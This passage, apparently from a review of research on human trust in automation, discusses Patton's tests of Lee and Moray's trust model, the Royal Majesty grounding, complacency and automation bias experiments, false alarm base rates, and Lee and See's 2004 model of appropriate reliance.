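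A model can also track changes within each operator but be little help in telling operators apart. Patton's (2023) Colorado State University dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collects published correlations between people's trust and their use of automation. The three from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, with 18 people, are −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17. Taken at face value, the more trusting operators used the automation slightly less, but with so few people, none of the three correlations is distinguishable from zero. For Muir and Moray's two experiments, Patton lists 0.71 and −0.16, so their strong link between trust and use came from only one experiment.

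The coefficients also do not transfer well to other settings. Raeth and Reising used the trust equation in a simulation of a three-hour bombing mission, divided into 12-second steps. They replaced the previous trial with an average over several past steps, set self-confidence at 100 minus the level of danger, and chose the weights in the use equation themselves. No real pilots took part, and the simulated experienced pilot left 29% of the workload to the automation during the first failure and 14% during the second. John Lee reminded them that his equation came from six-minute intervals. If a disturbance to trust shrinks by 43% in six minutes, there is no reason to expect it to shrink by as much in 12 seconds.

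### Patton's tests

Patton ran the most direct recent tests of whether trust minus self-confidence predicts the choice to use automation. In the first, 150 students dispatched delivery trucks as they filled up while also matching package codes. An automated aid flashed a message when a truck was ready, and was right on 13 of 15 trials. After trying the job with and without the aid, the students chose whether to have it for another block of trials, once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

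Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it twice. Self-confidence and the gap between self-confidence and trust both differed across all three groups, falling as use rose. This agrees with Lee and Moray. However, Patton collected the ratings after the block, to avoid prompting students to think about trust as they chose. Their choices could have shaped the ratings.

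The order of practice also affected how often students chose the aid, an effect the theory does not cover. Students who had first done the job by hand chose the aid more often than those who had started with it, even though the average gap between self-confidence and trust was nearly the same in both groups (1.00 and 1.03 on a ten-point scale). Patton suggests that people who begin by hand notice more clearly how much the aid helps.

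In the second experiment, 50 participants moved a ship around a screen to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted suspects and raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. Use of the aid correlated at 0.25 with trust and at 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence. Patton counts the second correlation as support for Lee and Moray, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06) and is barely higher than the correlation with trust alone.

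The third used the same task with 2, 15 or 28 other ships, and 86 people. These are its overall correlations with use of the aid, and the share of variance each one implies:

| Predictor | Correlation with use | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.12 | 1% |
| Self-confidence | −0.28 | 8% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | 0.32 | 10% |

Trust minus self-confidence was the best predictor of use of the automation, but most of its predictive power came from self-confidence. With only two ships on the screen, the difference hardly predicted use. In a regression that also included the number of ships, self-confidence still predicted use, but trust did not.

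Subtracting one rating from another leaves the random errors of both in the result. It also gives trust and self-confidence equal weight, which these correlations do little to justify. Patton tried to avoid the first problem by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task. The combined answers correlated with use at only 0.24, so subtraction remained the better predictor.

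Patton's 10% is not a fair test of Lee's 60.9% to 86.5%, because Lee's model included each operator's previous use and individual bias, which Patton's correlations left out. The comparison between conditions is closer to what Lee and Moray were modelling. When the number of ships increased from 2 to 15, average trust minus self-confidence rose from about zero to about one point, mostly because self-confidence fell while trust hardly changed. Use of the aid rose from 45% to 78%. But the task had also become harder, and the number of ships predicted use separately from self-confidence.

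The weak correlations are the relevant ones for predicting whether a particular person will use a particular system. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of trust and use and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army aviation report, still describes the match between self-reported trust and actual use as unclear.

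Self-confidence may matter most where people have to switch the automation on. Patton cites a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which the aid was always present, and trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. A person deciding whether to turn on an aid has to judge whether they need it, but if they receive its advice anyway, they only have to decide whether to believe it.

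## Complacency, misuse and disuse (1993 to 2010)

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought they were 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes to Boston. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Lee and Moray had studied operators who chose between manual and automatic control. On the *Royal Majesty*, however, automatic steering was routine, and nobody noticed for more than 33 hours that it had gone wrong. Cases like this led researchers, especially in aviation, to ask how people fail with automation as well as how they come to trust it.

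### How the *Royal Majesty* went off course

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes how the antenna cable of the ship's satellite positioning (GPS) receiver came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and ignores the sideways push of wind and current. It chirped for one second, then showed SOL and DR on its small screen, but it was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch could easily miss both signals. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions while the wind and sea carried the ship west.

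Most of the officers' checks could not have revealed the error. They plotted the ship's position every hour, but used positions from the same receiver. An alarm would sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres, but both now came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero metres, the setting for harbour. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, but the officers treated it as a backup and did not systematically compare it with the GPS.

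The crew's last chances to notice the error came from outside the ship. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected the one at the entrance to the lanes, but he did not confirm it by eye, and it probably marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer took no action.

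The NTSB concluded that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". It named overreliance on automation as a probable cause, along with inadequate training, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, which may have persuaded the officers that they needed no second source. To explain why experienced officers monitored so badly, the investigators cited experiments on pilots' tasks published two years before the accident.

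### Complacency in the laboratory

Aviation investigators blamed accidents on complacency long before anyone measured it. One definition, which the American research organisation MITRE (2021) quotes, refers to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". After an accident, almost any missed failure fits that description, so the word risked being just a label for a bad outcome.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tried to produce complacency under controlled conditions. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and manage the fuel in a set of tanks. They also had to catch any engine malfunctions missed by an automatic routine that monitored the gauges and corrected faults. For some people, the routine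 corrected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. Overall, the constant-reliability group detected about 33% of failures and the variable-reliability group about 82%. But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable.

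These participants missed failures when they had too much to do, whereas Bainbridge had worried about operators with too little to do. They caught the failures when they had nothing else to watch, so they could evidently see them, but they stopped looking while busy with the joystick and the fuel. Parasuraman's group later found the same pattern in experienced pilots, so lack of flying experience does not explain it. The laboratory automation failed much more often than most cockpit equipment does, and a pilot who has seen no failure for years may check it even less often.

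Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman also developed a questionnaire to identify people prone to complacency. Its questions cover confidence in everyday automation, such as cash machines and cruise control, on the theory that people who trust machines in general will monitor a particular machine less. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) compared the scores of 24 non-pilots with their performance on the same kind of simulation. Among high scorers, the correlation between score and detection rate was −0.42, as the theory predicts. But if half of the 24 were high scorers, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six.

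Later writers attribute to this research a comparison that points the other way, in which high scorers caught 53.4% of the failures and low scorers only 18.7%. Both results could be true, because the correlation applies only within the high-scoring group. The percentages would still count against the questionnaire, since the people it identifies as prone to complacency would be the better monitors. The sample was too small for either result to be reliable, and they give little reason to think that a general liking for automation predicts who will miss a failure.

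### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley combined this work with research on why people refuse automation. Besides misuse and disuse, they defined use, which is choosing to switch automation on or off, and abuse, which designers and managers commit.

| Term | What happens | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Operators choose when to have automation on | Trust, workload and risk, in combinations that differ between people |
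| Misuse | Operators rely on automation too much, monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions | Heavy workload, automation that is reliable and consistent, indicators that are easy to miss |
| Disuse | Operators neglect or switch off useful automation | Mostly false alarms |
| Abuse | Designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance | A view of the operator's job as whatever the automation leaves over |

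The last row, abuse, covers the leftover tasks that Bainbridge complained about, and places responsibility on the people who create them. Abuse can also lead to misuse and disuse. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers misused the automation, but the design made misuse easy. The installer had not connected the GPS receiver to a loud external alarm, although the receiver had a switch for one.

Riley's own experiments showed how hard it is to predict whether people will use automation. Students and airline pilots did two tasks at once and could give one of them to automation that was right either 90% or 50% of the time. The pilots relied on the automation more than the students did, and some continued to use it after it had failed. This is another sign that professional experience does not protect people from misuse. Experience may even encourage misuse, because pilots work every day with automation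 that rarely fails.

Disuse can have serious consequences. In January 1987 a Conrail locomotive passed a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. Someone had muted the warning whistle in the Conrail cab with tape, which people rarely do unless a whistle sounds too often. The crew had also been smoking marijuana, so the silenced whistle was only one of the causes.

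### Why most alarms can be false

Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose that a collision warning detects 99% of real conflicts and sounds in only 1% of safe cases, and that one case in 1,000 is a real conflict. In 100,000 cases there are 100 conflicts, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe cases. Of 1,098 alarms, therefore, only 99 are true, or about 9%. In general:

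share of alarms that are true = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the proportion of cases with a real event, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is very small, the second term in the brackets dominates unless f is very small too.

Designers can make the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more conflicts. If a higher threshold lowered the detection rate to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about 47% of alarms would be true, but the system would miss ten conflicts instead of one. Designers often prefer the sensitive setting because a missed collision is much worse than a needless warning, but this reasoning leaves out how operators respond to repeated false alarms. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* reports that pilots often disused early versions of the collision-avoidance system in airliners because they thought it gave too many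 alarms.

A pilot who doubts an alarm that is true 9% of the time has well-calibrated trust, but may still be wrong to ignore it. With about ten false alarms for every true one, responding is worthwhile whenever missing a conflict would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding needlessly. A possible collision obviously meets that condition. Better calibration alone would therefore not cure this kind of disuse.

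### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

The same warning system is rarely wrong when it is silent. In the first example, it stays silent in 98,902 of the 100,000 cases, and only one of those is a real conflict. An operator could reasonably doubt its alarms and still have complete confidence that there is no conflict when it is silent.

In 2001 the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which in his narrow sense is holding back while the system is silent. The distinction matters because false alarms should make people less likely to comply, whereas missed events should make them keep checking even when no warning has sounded. Lee and See report that people in Meyer's research were more cautious with automation that called for compliance, and more cautious still when the warning appeared together with the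 signal it was monitoring.

The separation between reliance and compliance is not complete. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both. This may be because false alarms are more noticeable. A person who checks a false alarm finds nothing, but learns of a miss only by discovering the event some other way. The result also supports the view that false alarms can do more harm than misses, though designers usually fear misses more.

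This makes a single rating of trust in a warning system hard to interpret. Someone who rates it five out of ten may be very confident that nothing is wrong when the system is silent but have very little faith in its alarms. The rating would average the two and predict neither their response to silence nor their response to alarms well.

### Expecting perfection

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied how visible errors affect people's use of a decision aid. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also classified each slide. Results published in 2002 showed that the students said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disuse the automated aid.

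Dzindolet and her colleagues explained the contradiction with a "perfect automation" schema. People expect a human adviser to make some mistakes but a machine to be right every time, so a machine's first errors can reduce trust more than the same errors made by a person. The schema alone does not explain why the students also tended to favour their own judgement over any aid, a tendency that recalls the role of self-confidence in Lee and Moray's equation.

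Experiments from 2003 tested the role of trust more directly. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance without changing the aid's reliability, which makes this some of the better evidence that trust affects behaviour.

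But the explanation also raised trust when the aid did not deserve it. Knowing that an aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a soldier makes its errors easier to understand but no less frequent. An explanation that corrects disuse of a good aid can therefore cause misuse of a poor one. The students also faced only minor consequences for their errors, and soldiers who might die because of a wrong answer could react differently.

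### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues examined the opposite failure, which they named automation bias, in which people accept what an aid tells them and stop looking for their own evidence. It produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the aid has not alerted them, and errors of commission, when people follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* made an omission error when he did not act on the red lights while the map display looked normal.

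In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students did a simulated flight task with or without an automated monitoring aid. Both groups had gauges that were always correct, and the experimenters told them so. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events 3% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

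The omission result is particularly strong because it has a comparison group. The students could do the task almost perfectly by hand, but an aid that was usually right made them worse when it was wrong. The commission rate has no such comparison, since people without an aid cannot follow its bad advice. They could still misread a gauge, but their 3% error rate on the other events suggests this was rare.

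Airline pilots also missed events that automation failed to handle or report. When Mosier and colleagues tested 25 of them in a simulator in 1998, the pilots missed about 55% of these events. The study had no group flying without automation, so it cannot show how many of these misses automation caused. The simulator also displayed a false engine-fire message without the other signs of a fire, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there, so they seem to have believed that they had checked.

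Simple remedies for automation bias have had limited success. Mosier's pilots did no better when the experimenters made them accountable for their performance, although those who felt more accountable made fewer errors. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second crew member may offer little protection if both rely on the same display.

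### When is it right not to look?

Neville Moray objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". In papers from 2000 (with Toshiyuki Inagaki) and 2003, he argued that a missed failure does not prove that the operator was monitoring badly. Attention is limited, and an operator who gives less of it to a reliable system has more left for other systems. To call an operator complacent, researchers would have to show that the operator looked at the system less often than an ideal monitor would have.

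A simple inspection model illustrates his point. Suppose that each look at a gauge costs c in attention taken from other work, faults occur r times an hour, and an unnoticed fault costs L for each hour it lasts. An operator who looks every T hours will find a fault after T/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is then c/T + rLT/2, which is lowest when:

T = √(2c / rL)

If faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer. Even an operator who follows this rule perfectly will miss some faults. If the best interval were 30 seconds and each fault stayed on the screen for ten seconds, the operator would catch only a third of the faults, the same share that the supposedly complacent group detected in 1993.

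The match is a coincidence, since the numbers are invented, but it shows why a low detection rate alone cannot establish complacency. Moray's objection also applies to the 1993 comparison between constant and variable automation. People whose automation kept changing in reliability had a good reason to look more often, so the difference between the groups could reflect sensible adjustment. But automation that missed nearly half of all malfunctions surely deserved close attention, and the constant-reliability condition, which produced complacency, included automation this unreliable.

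Parasuraman and Manzey replied by describing complacency as a shift of attention from an automated task to manual ones when several tasks compete. Researchers can record where people look instead of inferring their attention from missed failures. In a 2005 study by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers who missed a conflict after their automated aid failed had looked at the radar display less than those who detected it. This shows that attention was involved, but not that the controllers looked less than they should have, so it only partly answers Moray.

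The stronger part of the reply is that some people follow wrong advice even after checking it. Manzey and his colleagues found that some participants had looked at or clicked on all the information they needed to see that the advice was wrong, but had not taken it in. Moray's argument about how often to sample does not justify this error, because these people had already sampled the information.

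*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of the same shift in attention away from monitoring. A person's attitudes, the workload and the automation's reliability all contribute to the shift. The shift usually does no visible harm because the automation usually works, and it grows stronger over time unless the person notices a failure, which weakens it. The model explains why practice with reliable automation can make monitoring worse, but it includes so many influences that almost any single result could fit it.

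### How much of this is trust?

In this account, trust is one cause of poor monitoring, but the 1993 experiments suggest that it is not sufficient. People missed failures of constantly reliable automation when they had other tasks, but not when monitoring was their only job. The automation was equally trustworthy in both cases, and people had no obvious reason to trust it less when they had nothing else to do. Only the workload made them neglect a task, though trust may have affected which one.

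Many of the experiments also do not measure trust. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, note that most research relates the reliability of automation directly to its use. Adding trust improves the explanation only if trust predicts use better than reliability does, and for that, something besides reliability must affect trust. Dzindolet's explanations of errors are one such factor, and Chancey's later mediation study tested the link statistically.

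An aid's manners may also affect trust. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* describes an experiment in which 16 people diagnosed engine faults with an aid that was right about either six or eight out of ten malfunctions. The patient version gave a warning before offering advice and did not interrupt a check in progress. The impatient version interrupted and urged people on to the next step. Patience raised trust and the number of correct diagnoses, and people with the patient but less reliable aid did almost as well as those with the impatient but more reliable one. Higher trust might have improved the diagnoses, but interruptions can also disrupt diagnosis directly. A control group with less specific interruptions showed no such effect, but it had only four people.

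The *Royal Majesty* case shows a different limit. The GPS had given accurate positions for three and a half years, which justified a good deal of trust. An officer whose trust was perfectly calibrated to its average performance would still have expected it to be right that evening. He could have learned that the antenna had come loose only from the letters on the receiver's screen or from an independent check.

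## Lee and See's 2004 model of appropriate reliance

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See, then at the University of Iowa, proposed a theory of appropriate trust. Such a theory has to explain how the officers of the *Royal Majesty* could be right to trust their GPS for years but wrong to trust it on one evening. Researchers had already published many experiments on trust in automation, often with seemingly conflicting results, but nobody had reviewed them together. Lee and See combined these experiments with research on trust between romantic partners, colleagues and firms.

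Lee and See argue that trust matters when a machine is too complex for its operator to understand fully and no complete set of procedures covers its use. A manager who cannot watch every employee has to trust some of them in much the same way. An operator who fully understands a machine can work out when to use it, and one with complete procedures can look up the answer, so the theory explains little about how people use simple tools.

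### Attitude or willingness

The main alternative to Lee and See's definition of trust comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The model distinguishes being willing to take a risk from taking it. A supervisor who is willing to let an employee handle a major account risks nothing until she hands it over. In the model, she hands it over if her trust exceeds the risk she sees.

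Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that precedes a person's willingness to act. This lets researchers separate the effect of trust on that willingness from the effects of workload and self-confidence.

Mayer and colleagues' older definition also fits machines badly, because it covers only trust in another party who seems to act "with volition". In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to trust. By that test, it is doubtful whether anyone can trust a machine such as a pump. Researchers still apply the definition to automation, as *The future of mobility-as-a-service* does to automated vehicles.

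The two definitions are closer than they look, since Mayer and colleagues at one point call willingness to be vulnerable an "attitude". Using one word for both still causes confusion. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, then takes her usual road. Researchers who ask her about trust will reach the opposite conclusion from those who watch her drive. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* adds a third version, attributing to Lee and See a definition of trust as a "belief", which precedes trust in their model.

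Wisniewski and colleagues propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the intention that results when a person weighs that attitude against perceived risk. This would help experimenters specify what they have measured, but it does not fully reconcile the original definitions. Mayer and colleagues hold that people weigh trust itself against risk, and that the result is an action. Lee and See also include feeling in trust, and an operator can feel uneasy about leaving a controller unsupervised even after judging it to be sound.

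### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For a cruise control that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, performance is its record of keeping that distance. Process is measuring the gap by radar and braking when it shrinks, and purpose is motorway driving. A driver who knows only the record would not know that the system may not cope with pedestrians in town.

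The three grounds roughly match earlier accounts of trust between people, including the one that Muir borrowed from Rempel and colleagues:

| Ground | Mayer and colleagues | Rempel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability: skill in a particular area | Predictability |
| Process | Integrity: keeping to principles the other person accepts | Dependability |
| Purpose | Benevolence: wishing the other person well, apart from any profit | Faith |

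*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* says this approach comes most directly from Mayer and colleagues' 1995 paper, but Lee and See trace the three grounds for trusting automation to Lee and Moray's 1992 paper.

The three grounds match human qualities only loosely in places. A person of integrity keeps to their principles even when breaking them would be to their advantage, but an algorithm has no choice about following its rules. Lee and See also sort the terms from 14 earlier studies into the three grounds, not always consistently. They include predictability in their definition of performance but put it under process when classifying a 1967 study. A later questionnaire based on the three grounds also puts predictability under process, according to *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*.

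People can use one ground for trust to infer another. Months of steady flow suggest that a pump controller's algorithm is sound, and knowing the algorithm helps an operator predict the flow. Lee and See argue that trust with several grounds should therefore survive a failure better than trust with only one. A driver who knows that snow can block the radar may attribute a failure in a blizzard to the snow. If the driver's only reason for trusting the system was that it had always worked, the failure removes that reason.

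### Reasoning, categories and feelings

In the model, people process information about the automation in three ways. They process it analytically when they reason about it, for example by counting failures and estimating the consequences of the next one. They process it analogically when they put the machine in a familiar category or rely on its reputation, for example by trusting a new controller because it comes from a respected firm. They process it affectively when they respond with feeling, such as unease when a machine does something unexpected.

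A system's reputation can offset people's direct experience of it. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, false alarms tended to slow people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

Lee and See give feeling the largest role in trust, and hold that it influences reasoning more than reasoning influences it. Much of their evidence comes from neurology. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but did badly in a gambling game. Healthy players' skin showed signs of stress before risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could say which ones were risky. These studies show that feelings can guide decisions under uncertainty, but they did not involve decisions about whether to trust a machine.

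In a brain-imaging study by James Rilling and colleagues, people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. One brain region became active when either a person or a computer cooperated, while another became active only when a person did. Cooperating with a computer thus seems to produce some of the same brain activity as cooperating with a person.

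### Context and the closed loop

Trust also depends on the operator's personality, organisation and culture. Some people are generally more trusting than others. Julian Rotter's questionnaire on trust in other people measures this fairly consistently, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores seven months apart. High scorers are no more gullible than low scorers. Organisations affect trust because they spread reputations, and because people trust someone in a role, such as an engineer, for the training and regulation behind it. Kristiina Karvonen found cultural differences among online shoppers from Finland, Sweden and Iceland. All of them trusted a simple web design, but the Finns were the most wary of a complex one and the Icelanders the most trusting.

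Lee and See connect these parts in a loop. Information about the automation shapes beliefs, beliefs shape trust, and trust influences whether the person relies on the automation, which in turn produces new information. An operator who distrusts a controller tends not to use it, so they may never see the evidence that would restore their trust.

A small initial difference in trust can therefore grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller deserves a trust rating of 85. Two operators rate their own manual skill at 60, and each uses whichever they trust more. One starts with a trust of 62 in the controller and the other with 58. If each shift of use closes 30% of the gap between an operator's trust and 85, the first operator's trust rises to 69, 74 and then 77. The second operator never switches the controller on, so their trust stays at 58. After three shifts, the difference between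 them has grown from 4 points to 19, although both followed the same sensible rule.

This helps explain why some operators settle on fully manual or fully automatic control. The loop can also keep trust too high, because an operator who trusts a controller checks it less, misses some of its faults, and may come to trust it even more.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration alone does not ensure that trust is appropriate. Consider an aid that is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, with the two equally common. A user always expects it to be right 75% of the time. (Trust is not really a percentage, but treating it as one makes the comparison simple.)

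| Weather | Aid is right | User's trust | Error in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 75% | 15 points too low |
| Fog | 60% | 75% | 15 points too high |
| Average | 75% | 75% | None |

The user's trust matches the aid's average reliability, but it is too low in clear weather and too high in fog. The consequences depend on how well the user does the task alone. Someone who is right 70% of the time without the aid, whatever the weather, will always follow it and score 75%, but could score 80% by working alone in fog. Someone who is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather, will always reject the aid and score 80%, but could score 85% by using it in clear weather. The same level of trust therefore leads the weaker user to misuse the aid and the stronger user to disuse it.

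Lee and See use two more terms, resolution and specificity, to describe mismatches between trust and capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the user's trust were 73% in fog and 77% in clear weather, it would move in the right direction, but by only four points when the aid's capability changed by 30. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular time or part of the system. Trust has high temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. If the user's trust drops by the full 30 points, but only an hour after the fog arrives, it has good resolution but poor temporal specificity.

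Functional specificity means that trust reflects the capability of each function or mode. A driver might trust a car to stay in its lane but not to brake for a cyclist. Muir and Moray's milk-plant operators showed some functional specificity when their distrust was limited to the faulty component. But *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) still treats trust in systems with several components as an unresolved question. The milk-plant operators trained on a few clearly separate components, while the owner of a car or a phone may not know which system is responsible for which function.

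Wisniewski and colleagues object that even accurate trust in the aid can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the weaker user learns that the aid is right only 60% of the time in fog. If she thinks she is right 50% of the time herself, but is actually right more than 60% of the time, she will follow the aid when she would have done better alone. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore ask whether the person made the choice that the real gains and losses favoured. This is a better test of a decision than calibration, resolution and specificity, which are more useful for finding out why someone made a bad one.

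### Trusting a person and trusting a machine

Lee and See argue that a machine embodies the intentions of its designers, even though it has none of its own and so cannot be loyal or benevolent. An operator can therefore ask whether the designers built it for the job at hand. Lee and See add that people may attribute motives to machines anyway, especially ones that talk. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, progress in AI has led researchers to pay more attention to the intentions people infer from automation.

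Trust between people is also symmetrical, in that each person knows the other is judging them and may behave well to earn trust. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, tested whether this matters when people hand over a task. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of the pump. Some knew they were delegating to an automatic controller, while others thought they were delegating to another operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases.

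Trust dropped quickly when the pump performed badly, whether people thought their partner was a human or an automatic controller. Trust was related to delegation in the same way in both cases, though more weakly with the supposed human. In a second experiment, people with a supposed human partner delegated more if they thought the partner would consider them untrustworthy. With the automatic controller, this made no difference. The difference may arise because operators feel wholly responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a colleague.

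This is strong evidence that beliefs about a partner matter, because the controller was the same in both conditions. The relationship between trust and delegation was also similar, which gives qualified support to borrowing theories from human trust. But people do not always favour one kind of partner. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people simultaneous advice on X-ray images from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and found high disuse of both.

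The third difference is the order in which trust develops. Muir had expected trust to develop in stages that ended with faith, but she and Moray found that faith came first. Lee and See explained this by dropping the idea of fixed stages. In their account, trust depends on whatever information is available, so faith can come first when a new operator has read what a machine is for but hasn't yet seen it work.

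Long and colleagues found that dependability came first instead, so the result that needed explaining may not have been real. The explanation still fits this finding, but only because it allows any order. A proper test would give one group of operators a description of the machine's purpose and another a record of its performance, then check whether the two groups initially based their trust on different things.

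### Advice to designers

Lee and See tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Designers should reveal intermediate steps in the automation's calculations, explain its purpose, and show how it has performed and how its performance depends on circumstances. For the aid in the weather example, a display reading "right in 60% of foggy cases" would be much more useful than one giving the overall 75%.

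The look of a display can affect trust in helpful or harmful ways. In one experiment, the brightness of each source on a screen indicated its reliability, and people gave more weight to the more reliable sources. In another study, pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, which made the advice more persuasive but no more accurate. Lee and See are cautious about human-like voices for the same reason, since people may expect a machine that talks like a person to be as capable as one.

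The most accurate algorithm may also be the hardest to understand, so Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable one will sometimes be the better choice. For example, an aid that fails only in fog may serve operators better than a slightly more accurate one that fails without warning. They had no experiments to show how much accuracy is worth giving up. They would also give the automation final authority over some decisions that leave no time for human judgement, so the operator's trust would no longer affect those decisions.

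### Testing the model

In 2004 the parts of the model about faults and performance had the best support. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, operators rated their trust on separate scales for performance, process and purpose. The performance rating depended most on changes in the plant's output, while the process rating depended most on whether there was a fault. This suggests that operators distinguished between these grounds for trust to some extent. But much of the evidence came from simulated milk plants, and Lee had helped to produce it.

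Other parts of the model rested on analogy. Lee and See's evidence that trust is more robust when it has several grounds came mainly from research on relationships between people. Their evidence for the leading role of feeling came mostly from studies of other kinds of decision. They acknowledged that very little research had examined individual, organisational or cultural influences on trust in automation.

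Stephanie Merritt later tested how feelings affect trust in an automated aid and reliance on it. Participants watched film clips that put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with the aid's help. Happiness raised trust in the aid and liking for it. Only liking predicted reliance early in the task, and trust predicted it later. Participants' beliefs about the aid's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

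In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a dissertation that Merritt supervised, Shirase (2026) also used an X-ray aid but found no significant relationship between emotion and trust or reliance. Shirase examined happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear, and succeeded in inducing some of these emotions. People's general tendency to trust strongly predicted their initial trust.

The effect of a passing mood therefore looks unreliable. However, Merritt's film clips were unrelated to the aid, whereas Lee and See were mainly interested in feelings that a machine's own behaviour provokes. An experiment on those feelings would need to make one machine more surprising than another without making it less accurate.

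The loop predicts that a bad start will be hard to overcome. Jean Fox and Deborah Boehm-Davis reported in 1998 that when traffic information began unreliable and then improved, drivers' trust and reliance remained lower. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues found something similar when people had to identify the dominant colour. Trust declined even among people whose aid improved from 50% reliability, but it increased among those whose aid improved from 70%. Trust may therefore recover from a poor start if the aid is not too unreliable at first.

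Neither result shows that disuse is the cause, because people who keep using an improving aid may still trust it less because of its early errors. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by letting some people ignore the aid while requiring others to keep using it.

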